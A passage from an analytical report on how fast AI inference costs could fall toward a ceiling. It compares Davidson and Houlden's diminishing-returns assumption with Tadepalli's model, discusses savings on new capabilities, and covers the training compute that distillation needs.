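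The formula from the previous section shows when efficiency would reach the ceiling, which happens sooner if research speeds up:

| Remaining factor | At 0.92 log points a year | At twice that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 | 5.0 years | 2.5 years |

The acceleration would probably end well before efficiency reached the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume that the returns fall by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reach zero at the ceiling. Returns that start at 1.07 would then fall below 1 after 6.5 percent of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. With tenfold headroom, this happens once efficiency has risen by about 16 percent. If the returns start at 2.52, the top of Tadepalli's interval, efficiency can rise fourfold with the same headroom before they fall below 1.

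Davidson and Houlden themselves expect progress to continue for much longer, because they estimate that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement remain. That estimate covers all software progress rather than inference cost at fixed capability. They also concede that their rule for falling returns could be too strict or too lenient.

### Savings on new capabilities

Models can keep getting more capable after the cost of running today's level of capability has stopped falling. For example, an agent that chooses better experiments can get more research out of the same chips without becoming any cheaper to run. Tadepalli's model counts this as a gain in efficiency, so efficiency as the model defines it could keep growing after the cost at fixed capability had reached its minimum.

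Each new capability also brings new opportunities to cut costs. The first model to reach a new level is often large and writes long answers, and its developer has had little time to tune the software or train a smaller replacement. The price data fit this pattern, with the price of a given score falling fastest soon after a model first reaches it.

But those savings start from a higher cost. If a new model costs 20 times as much per task as the old one, chips that ran 30,000 agents can run only about 1,500, and a later 20-fold saving brings the number back to 30,000. The new model speeds up research only if it does the work much better or can do tasks that the old one couldn't.

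Reducing the cost of running a new capability can also take a lot of training compute. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold through distillation and longer training takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. If the number of chips is fixed, the developer has to take that compute away from agents or experiments. So although new capabilities can extend the period of falling costs, the number of automated researchers may not keep growing.
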